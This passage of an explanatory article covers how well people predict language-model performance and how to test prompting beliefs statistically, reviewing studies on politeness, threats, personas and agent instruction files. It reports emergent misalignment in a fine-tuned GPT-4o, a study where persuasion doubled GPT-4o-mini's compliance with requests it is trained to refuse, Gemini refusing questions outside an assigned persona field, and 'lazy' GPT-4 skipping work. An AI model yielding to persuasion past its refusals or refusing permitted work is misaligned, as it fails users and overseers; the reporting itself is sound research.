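That much is logic, and it shows only that the reversal is possible. To see whether it happens, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's beliefs matched their answers. For a belief $b$ and an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it's wrong, the score is

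$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

before rescaling to run from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when their confidence reaches $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so a threshold of 99% means an $\alpha$ of 99. Four of the eight models show the pattern (higher is better):

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
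| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scores best. This is likely because a strong model usually gets the first question right too, which makes people more confident that it will answer related questions correctly, including those it will get wrong.

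But the reversal is tiny. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that they gave it roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think, not answers from people. The score also averages beliefs without simulating anyone's decisions, and a person who insists on 99% confidence wouldn't use a model they rated at 62%. The argument about misplaced trust is sound, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the riskier choice.

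### Judging an answer that is already there

People might predict better when they can read the model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

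They compared people's confidence with the model's own, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to its possible answers. Chatbot users normally never see these probabilities. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60. People were also overconfident about the exam questions, and their calibration error was much larger than the models'.

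The choice of questions may explain some of that overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues spread them across the range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%. Participants couldn't have known that the models would be unsure about so many of the questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain participants' poor discrimination, however, because a set with many clear successes and clear failures should make the two easier to tell apart.

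In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the level of confidence they expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while minimal ones gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with minimal ones. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because people who rank responses tend to prefer detailed ones.

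People paid attention to the stated confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, calibration and discrimination improved. The participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because people who could tell that an answer was doubtful still didn't know the right one.

Asking the model to predict its own performance doesn't easily solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them, and all of them overestimated their success rates. The experiment excluded hidden reasoning because a model could have used it to solve the task before giving its estimate.

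### What specialists expected

AI researchers have theories about how models work, so they might predict better than people recruited online. One informal test involves emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs the research nonprofit TruthfulAI, describes how his team further trained GPT-4o on code with security holes. The users in the training examples hadn't asked for the holes, and the responses didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis in conversations unrelated to code.

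The team hadn't predicted this either. Team member Jan Betley explained, in remarks collected in the blog post *on emergent misalignment*, that they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. When they asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

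Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible findings, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones. They rated the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This design is better than asking "would you have expected this?", which reveals that it happened. But surprise ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be scored for calibration, and Evans himself calls it "a little survey".

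The survey was most useful once the result was public and a number of people called the result obvious. One critic argued that a model trained to undermine users in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans pointed to the survey and added that a good theory would also have to explain the other findings. For example, the misalignment mostly disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Another commenter, Teortaxes, admitted to having expected the model to become less capable in general and more inclined to hacking, a sensible guess that was specific enough to be proved wrong.

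Researchers have since proposed explanations, including some based on the character that a model plays, but the result may be less clear-cut than it first looked. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment and found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. Most of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the data, and the quick reversal no longer held once the researchers evened out the lengths. It would have been hard to predict this from a description of the experiment.

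The researchers surveyed had to predict what a new kind of training would do to a model. Most practitioners only need to predict what an existing model will do with their next prompt, and researchers could be good at that even if they are poor at predicting the effects of training.

### Do these failures carry over to daily work?

There are good reasons to think that people do better on their own tasks. Vafa and colleagues' respondents had seen a single answer from an unnamed model, while someone who has used the same chatbot for invoices all year has seen hundreds on nearly the same task. Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check an answer, and when they overruled the model they were right only 33% of the time. Anthropic's accountant, who notices the month-end case that the script gets wrong, is in a much stronger position. (Participants who rated their own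 knowledge of a topic above 50% judged GPT-3.5's answers no better than the rest, but that was self-assessment, and few people in the sample are likely to have been experts.)

GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama-2 are also several generations old, which matters because current models get more questions right. A user who always expects success will therefore be right more often. That doesn't show that users can predict the remaining failures, which may be harder to predict now that they are rare.

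Experience with a model can also mislead people. Llama-2 failed on a football puzzle almost identical to one it had just solved, so even a very similar task can be a poor guide. People also tend to give a model the tasks they think it can do, so they never find out whether they were wrong about the others. And daily feedback is only useful if they judge the results accurately. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people used models for three tasks, including writing an outreach message and generating an image, after receiving descriptions that framed the models differently. Their ratings reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Someone who judges results this way could use a model for months without correcting a mistaken belief about it.

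The benchmark experiments therefore don't show how well an experienced user predicts a model's performance on routine work. Measuring that would require recording the user's prediction before each response and scoring it against a suitable baseline. Carlini's baseline of 50% is too easy to beat. If a model succeeds on 90% of a person's tasks, saying 90% every time gives an average log loss of about 0.33, less than half the loss from always saying 50%, and requires no understanding of the model. A practitioner who knows something about when the model fails should be able to get below 0.33.

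## How to test an intuition about a prompt

A belief about one prompt is easier to check than a person's whole understanding of a model, because you can run a short prompt hundreds of times in an afternoon. Most of the work is setting up a fair comparison. Suppose the user with the restaurant bill wants to know whether adding "check your work" makes a chatbot better at splitting bills.

### From a belief to a comparison

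The user has to define "better" as an outcome that a stranger could score. For example, they might count an answer as a success if every person's share is right to the cent. That doesn't measure other things the phrase could affect, such as how clearly the model sets out its calculations, so a user who cares about those has to score them separately.

The user should write down the scoring rule before reading any answers, and the rule should cover borderline cases, such as an answer that gets the shares right but adds a service charge nobody mentioned. Someone who decides such cases while scoring will tend to favor the prompt they hope will win. *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop* recommends settling the criteria before changing the prompt, and having two people apply them independently until they mostly agree. A simpler process is enough for bills, since a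 short script can check the shares.

The two prompts should be identical except for the phrase. The model version, system prompt and settings stay the same, and each trial starts in a new chat so that earlier attempts aren't in the context. Alternating between the prompts means that if the service changes partway through, the change affects both. A third prompt that ends with "thanks in advance" would test whether any extra sentence has the same effect.

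The test bills should resemble the ones the user will ask about, and they should leave room for improvement. If the model already gets 99% of them right, no phrase can raise accuracy by ten percentage points. If the set includes bills the model previously got wrong, the tester should run both prompts on them again, because simply retrying the original prompt would correct some of those answers.

A script can't check whether a summary is friendly or an essay is persuasive, so people often use a second model as a judge. Judges are also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judging prompts with the same meaning led GPT-4o-mini to prefer the same response on only eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions is a small sample, but Messing (2026) found a related problem at a larger scale in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,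 Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In the two applications he examined, analyses that didn't account for the choice of judge and judging prompt produced standard errors 53% to 70% too small.

A judge can also mislead when it agrees closely with human raters. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated experiments in which there was no real difference to find. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. A judge could agree with people about nearly every answer and still slightly prefer long ones, which would favour whichever prompt produces longer answers. Arawjo recommends having people score a random sample of the answers, using those scores to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the comparison for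 it.

### How often luck picks a winner

Suppose "check your work" does nothing, and the model splits bills correctly 60% of the time with or without it. The user tries each prompt five times. The two prompts get the same number right about 25% of the time:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}\right]^2 \approx 0.25$$

The other 75% splits evenly, so the useless phrase looks better about 37% of the time.

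Most people try more than one idea. If the user tests five useless changes this way, each against five fresh baseline trials, the chance that at least one looks better is $1-(1-0.374)^5$, or about 90%. Reusing five baseline trials for all the comparisons lowers that chance to about 70%, but then one unlucky baseline can make several useless changes look good.

Outputs from the same prompt can vary enough between runs to matter when testing an intuition about it. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt accounted for 4% of the variation in how much the models produced, while repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 34%. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36% and repeated runs for 11%.

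A significance test gives some protection against mistaking chance for an effect. Its p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change did nothing, and researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. But with five independent tests of useless changes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 23%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five needs a p-value below 0.01. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold.

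The correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison, including those that found nothing useful. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects across all the pairs it compares, so a user can't correct only for the few worth reporting. Someone who has been adjusting a prompt for weeks may no longer know how many comparisons they have made.

The user also needs enough trials to notice a real improvement. Suppose the phrase raises the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with $\bar p$ halfway between them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) at the 5% level, each prompt needs

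$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

independent trials. The size of the rise makes an enormous difference:

| Rise in success rate | Independent trials per prompt |
|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | about 82 |
| 60% to 70% | about 356 |
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 |

Before testing a phrase, the user should decide how large an improvement would be worth having and how many trials to run. If they instead check after every few trials and stop when the phrase is ahead, they are more likely to mistake luck for a real improvement.

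If the test finds no difference, the phrase might still have a small effect. To support a claim of no meaningful difference, the user has to choose a margin beforehand and show that the difference lies within it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses this design to compare prompts for eight reasoning models on law-school admission questions, with a margin of two percentage points.

### Why 360 trials can be worth 38

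The user might collect 20 bills and run each one 18 times per prompt, but those 360 trials wouldn't count as 360 independent trials toward the target of 356. If the model almost always gets one bill right and almost always gets another wrong, repeating each bill adds little information after the first few runs.

The within-question correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 if two answers to the same bill are no more alike than answers to different bills, and 1 if a bill always gets the same result. With $m$ questions tried $K$ times each, the trials are worth

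$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mK}{1+(K-1)\rho} = \frac{360}{1+17\times 0.5} \approx 38$$

independent ones when $\rho$ is 0.5. Running each bill a million times would only raise this to 40. The standard error of the success rate is about 8 points, when a naive calculation would put it at 2.6.

Errors of this size occur in practice. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compared naive standard errors with ones that allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Rewordings of a question are also related, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and its paraphrases as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

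The figure of 38 applies to one prompt's success rate on bills in general. The user wants the difference between two prompts, and can measure that much more precisely by running both on the same bills and subtracting the scores bill by bill. A hard bill lowers both scores, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{m}}$$

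Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances between repeated answers to the same question under each prompt, and $\omega^2$ is how much the true difference between the prompts varies from question to question.

With both success rates near 60% and a $\rho$ of 0.5, giving each prompt its own 20 bills leads to a standard error of 11.3 points on the difference between the rates. If both prompts get the same 20 bills instead, and the bills' success rates under the two prompts have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 4.3 points, about the same as with 257 independent trials per prompt. Pairing can't remove the random variation in individual answers, or the uncertainty because the phrase may help with some kinds of bill and hurt with others.

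That is still not quite enough to detect a ten-point rise reliably. Under the same assumptions, the user could reach 80% power in several ways:

| Trials per bill, for each prompt | Bills needed | Total trials per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 | 208 |
| 5 | 57 | 285 |
| 18 | 30 | 540 |

Testing new bills is a better use of money than repeating tests on the same ones, but repeats help when good test questions are scarce. The correlations here are invented, and a small pilot would provide real ones.

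*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how far apart two models' scores must typically be to count as significantly different on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The threshold was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Two versions of a prompt on one model will often behave more alike than two models do, so these methods could help at least as much when comparing prompts.

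If each prompt gets one yes-or-no result per bill, the analysis can be as simple as counting the bills on which the prompts disagree. If the phrase corrected the result on 15 bills and made it wrong on 12, that is about what chance would produce. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the user wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between repeats but triples the variance between questions, and averaging over repeats can no longer reduce the total variance.

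### Rewording the prompts

So far the user has tested three particular words. If the belief is about *checking*, it should also hold for "verify the total" and "go over the sums again", and for other ways of asking the model to split the bill. Repeating the same prompt can't show whether it does. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked genes from a fixed set of results, and some gave nearly the same list each time for one prompt, but a very different list for a prompt with almost the same meaning.

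Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, and early results suggested it could be severe. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on one task varied by up to 76 points between equivalent layouts. Across models and tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points.

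A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two Llama models beat the other by at least two points, switching layouts made it lose by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Each test was right about the layout it used, but didn't show which model was better in general.

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) found that adding one space at the start or end of a prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers. Accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%, because nearly as many answers became correct as became incorrect. Some answers might also have changed if the same prompts had simply been rerun, even at temperature 0.

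Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring. The usual method for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, and Sclar and colleagues had scored most of their results in much the same way. A model could be marked wrong even if it was about to write a correct answer in another form.

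Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions and scored the answers twice, once with the rigid methods and once with a model judge that checked whether the meaning was right. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ran from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid scoring and half a point with the judge. On mathematics problems, rigid scoring was about as stable as the judge when the software could recognise equivalent expressions.

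This explains a large part of the early findings, though individual answers still changed. Human raters checked a sample of the responses, and on 27% of the questions, rising to 48% on the hardest science questions, at least one version of the instructions led to a different verdict from the others. These changes matter to someone with one important question, even if they matter little for average accuracy. An answer in the wrong form is also a real failure when a program needs the bare letter "B".

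More recent models are still sensitive to how a prompt is written. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, spacing changes, paraphrases and other edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging edit to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. These figures probably overstate the effect, because each is the worst result from several edits and each edit was run only once, so chance drops in score are counted as sensitivity.

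For the bill-splitter, the most likely problem is that the wording shifts the results modestly, which could still be as much as the effect being tested. Trying three or four versions of each prompt would reveal this. A model can write the versions, but someone has to check that they still ask for the same thing. In one project described in *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop*, only about half of the first batch of automatic rewordings were close enough to the original question and different enough from each other.

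*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is a good example of the whole procedure. In its tests, models choose which of two subjects they would attend to first. A model rewrote 285 prompts under strict instructions to keep the facts and options the same, and two judges rejected any version that changed the meaning or barely changed the words. The four models tested showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices between the original and rewritten prompts in the remaining 262 pairs.

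If the phrase still helps, the user can run the same comparison on a second model. Failure there would limit the belief to the first model without refuting the original result. The last step is a single comparison on fresh bills, with the prompts, scoring rule and number of trials fixed in advance. A smaller gain on the new bills is normal, since the winning prompt's first score was probably partly luck.

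### The winter break test

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving shorter answers or explaining how to do a task without doing it. One asked for a file with many entries and got a template with one entry. OpenAI replied on 8 December that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, and that the change wasn't intentional. Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December, an idea that became known as the winter break hypothesis.

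On 11 December, the developer Rob Lynch posted a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter responses when its prompt gives the month as December. He gave the model the same coding task with two system prompts, one stating that it was May and the other that it was December, and collected 477 responses for each. The May responses averaged 4,298 characters and the December ones 4,086, or 5% fewer. A t-test, which compares averages, gave a p-value below 0.000000228. If the date made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear less than once in four million such experiments.

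The tiny p-value was due more to the number of responses than to the size of the effect. It implies a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, so response lengths in the two months overlapped heavily.

A replication soon failed to find a significant difference. According to Ximalaya's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a secondhand summary, a user generated 80 responses for each month in the prompt-testing program ChainForge and got a p-value of about 0.089. The user was probably Arawjo, who helped develop ChainForge. van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reported Arawjo's objection that response lengths don't follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes. Using a test suited to such data, Arawjo found no significant difference and concluded there was no evidence of a seasonal effect.

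The replication is weaker evidence against Lynch's result than it seems. If the effect was as large as Lynch measured, 80 responses per month would give a significant result only about 56% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 140 per month. With 80 per month, a p-value of 0.089 implies a gap of roughly 0.27 standard deviations, which is close to Lynch's if it went in the same direction. The objection to the t-test is also less serious with 477 responses in each group, because averages of that many values are close to a bell curve unless the data are extremely lopsided.

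Ximalaya says the tests may have differed in temperature and in whether the testers counted characters or tokens, as well as in sample size and statistical test. It says the original test cost about $28 per run, which may have discouraged larger attempts. Press reports at the time also conflicted. Jeffrey wrote in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* that others had reproduced Lynch's result, but didn't name them. Semafor called the hypothesis "not proven".

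Lynch's numbers are reasonable evidence that changing the date shortened this model's answers to this task. But all 954 responses came from one question, so they can't show what happens with other tasks. They also cover only two months, so they can't show that December is special; May might differ just as much from June. And a 5% drop in length is much milder than refusing to fill in a file. By February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy (Fortune, 2024), but that didn't help answer the question about the date.

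A proper test of the holiday theory would have run each of perhaps a hundred coding tasks with all twelve months and several ways of stating the date, and scored whether the code was complete. If the theory was right, completeness should have dipped in December, and probably also in August if the model was trained on enough office email from France, where many people take holidays that month.

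## What controlled tests of popular prompting advice found

Several popular beliefs about prompts have been tested better than the winter break theory. In 2025, researchers at the Generative AI Labs at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, published four *Prompting Science* reports on politeness, step-by-step reasoning, tips and threats, and expert personas. They asked models the same hard exam questions many times, changing one thing about the prompt. None of the advice reliably improved accuracy across models, but one result in the first report helps explain why people believe in it.

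### "Please" and "I order you"

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% of the questions right, while skilled people from outside it get 34%, even with half an hour per question and web access. Each model answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

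The researchers then counted the questions that each model got right in at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 trials. Comparing each pair of the polite, commanding and plain wordings at all three thresholds on both models gives 18 comparisons. Only one had a p-value below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. In that comparison, the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini got right in at least 51 trials was 6.6 percentage points higher with "please". For GPT-4o, it was 4 points lower.

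The wording sometimes made a large difference on individual questions. GPT-4o scored 61 points higher with the first wording on one question, and 63 points higher with the second wording on another. With 100 trials per prompt, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 25 points on any of the 198 questions. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest gaps in each direction, and 17 of those 20 remain statistically significant after a correction for 198 comparisons.

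The gaps are probably larger than a chatbot user would see, because the researchers ran everything at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely next token. If two tokens are almost tied at the point that determines the answer, adding "please" can shift their probabilities slightly and turn a nearly constant failure into a nearly constant success. With ordinary sampling, the same shift might change the success rate by only a few percentage points.

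### How a phrase with no average effect wins converts

An average effect of zero can mean that a phrase does nothing, or that it helps on some questions and hurts on others. In the second case, people who use the phrase can easily think it works.

Suppose 40 questions are sensitive to wording. On 20 of them, a model is right 65% of the time with "please" and 35% of the time with "I order you". On the other 20, the rates are reversed, so each wording scores 50% overall. Now suppose a user starts with "please" and switches to "I order you" only after a wrong answer. On average, "please" fails on 20 questions, and "I order you" works better on 13 of them. Switching fixes about 11 of the 20 failures, while retrying with "please" fixes about 9.

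The user is right that switching helped, but wrong to conclude that models respond better to orders. Someone who starts with orders and switches to "please" gets the same benefit and draws the opposite lesson. Neither notices that switching can also turn right answers wrong, because people rarely try a new phrase on a question the model has already got right. Careful checking can reinforce the mistake, since the difference may well hold up if the user reruns both prompts a hundred times on the original question. They would have to try other questions to find out that it doesn't generalise.

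The same arithmetic gives some support to the habit of rewording a question after a bad answer, even though no particular rewording is responsible for the improvement. It would be more useful to know in advance which wording suits which question. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, had some success with this. They tested three open models by putting short emotional sentences before questions from six benchmarks, which covered subjects including mathematics, medicine and social situations. Using the same emotion for every question usually changed accuracy very little. "I am extremely angry" had little more effect than "I am angry", and sentences written by people gave broadly similar results to ones written by GPT-4o.

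They then trained a small program to choose one of six emotions for each question, using the model's results on every training question with all six emotions. This gave more reliable gains than the fixed emotions did on average, so the effects on single questions seem partly predictable. But a user can't do this by intuition, because the program relied on those results.

### Tips and threats

In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on a podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them". The third Wharton report tested this claim and the older belief that models do better when offered a tip. According to Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin’s Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy*, the researchers used five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions, plus 100 engineering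 questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and ran each question 25 times per prompt.

The study compared eight prompts with a baseline. Some offered $1,000 or a trillion dollars for a right answer. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. One was a mock email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed, and another cast the model as someone who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment. The researchers concluded that neither threats nor offers of payment effectively improved performance on these benchmarks.

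A single good result is weak evidence that a prompt works, because testing eight prompts on five models and two sets of questions makes 80 comparisons with the baseline. Even if none of the prompts had any effect, about four of those comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% level.

On single questions, the prompts raised accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 35. These swings are much weaker evidence than those in the first report because they rest on fewer trials. If a model gets a question right half the time, two identical prompts tried 25 times each will differ by 36 points or more about 1.5% of the time. With thousands of combinations of question, prompt and model, some swings of this size could easily be due to chance.

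Other experiments have found larger effects of tone, but not in a consistent direction. Dobariya and Kumar (2025) attracted attention by reporting in *Mind Your Tone* that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. They used 50 questions, so the difference amounts to two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) tested the model again for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, it scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones.

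The longer paper also covers 570 questions from the benchmark MMLU, with ten runs per tone. Its prompts included flattery ("you are never wrong") and threats ("I will destroy you"). Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
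| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |

Brin's claim holds for one of these four models, which gained 1.3 points, or seven or eight questions. The gain is statistically significant, but the test compares ten runs on the same 570 questions. It shows that the difference is repeatable on those questions, but is weak evidence about new ones. The threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points. Some of that drop may come from missing answers rather than wrong ones. A script looked for the letter of the chosen option, so a model that replied to the threat without choosing an option would presumably have scored zero for that question.

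*Mind Your Tone* doesn't show a clear advantage for rudeness, and *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) points slightly towards civility. In the latter, neutral or very polite prompts beat very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons across GPT, Gemini and Llama models, though none of the differences for Gemini were statistically significant. In *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues used 1,500 prompts in three languages and found that the effect of politeness depended on both the language and the model. Llama was the most sensitive to tone, with a range of 11.5%.

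Social pressure does seem to affect whether a model will do something. In a separate study, summarised in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to do things it is trained to refuse. It complied in 33.3% of control conversations and in 72.0% of those that used classic persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, but pressure can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have. A user who has talked a model out of a refusal may reasonably believe that pressure works, but that doesn't show it will also help with a chemistry question.

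### Expert personas

Prompts often assign the model a role, such as "You are a world-class physicist," and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all recommended this. The fourth Wharton report tested expert personas on six models. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the questions came from two graduate-level tests, nearly 200 from one and 300 from the other, and covered science, engineering and law. The researchers ran each question 25 times with each prompt.

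In Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, expert personas gave no consistent improvement. Matching the expertise to the question made little difference, and a physics expert did about as well on physics as a model with no persona. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer questions outside its assigned field on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, and for some questions it refused in more than 10 of the 25 trials.

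The toddler result shows that models do respond to personas. A persona can evidently stop a model from using knowledge it has, but calling the model an expert doesn't give it more knowledge. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, thinks personas mattered more for early models. If so, people who learned the technique in 2023 may have been right to use it then.

### "Think step by step"

The second report is about asking a model to reason step by step, which helped early models a lot, for reasons that depend on what happens inside them. By 2025, the benefit had shrunk. Wharton Generative AI Labs found that the request produced modest average gains in models that don't reason by default, but also made their answers more variable, which matters to anyone who needs the same right answer every time. A model's average can rise because it does better on hard questions, even if it occasionally gets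 wrong some easy ones that it used to get right.

Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer to answer. You'd expect this if the model already works through the problem in its hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes the same issue with telling Claude Opus 5 to double-check.

### Does any of this apply outside exams?

One objection to these tests is that people rarely ask chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions. They want an email in the right tone or a program that works, and a prompt might help with those tasks without changing a score on physics questions. The Wharton researchers acknowledge that academic benchmarks may not reflect all real uses.

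The effect of a persona depends on the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests. On MMLU, personas lowered accuracy in all four subject areas, and short personas did less damage than long ones. On MT-Bench, long expert personas improved scores in five of eight categories, including writing and role-play. The largest gain was 0.65 points on a ten-point scale, for extracting information from a text. Coding scores fell by the same amount. A marketing copywriter and a programmer could therefore hold opposite beliefs about personas and both be right.

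Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes* describes two online experiments in which improvements in open-ended creative work came overwhelmingly from using a better model rather than from better prompting.

Researchers have to watch a model work to learn about effort and long tasks. The best evidence comes from agents, which are models that can read files, run commands and keep going until they finish a job.

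### Instruction files for coding agents

Many developers now write their advice to a coding agent in a file, usually called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent reads it at the start of every task. More than 60,000 public code repositories have such a file. It typically describes how the project is organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests. The companies that make the agents recommend these files, and many agents can generate one.

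*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help agents fix bugs and add features. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark drawn from 11 popular projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files. Four agents tried each task once without a file and once with a file written by a model, and tried the new tasks once more with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

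Model-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 points on the standard tasks and 2 points on the new ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The files did make the agents more expensive to run, as these average costs per task show for the new set:

| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
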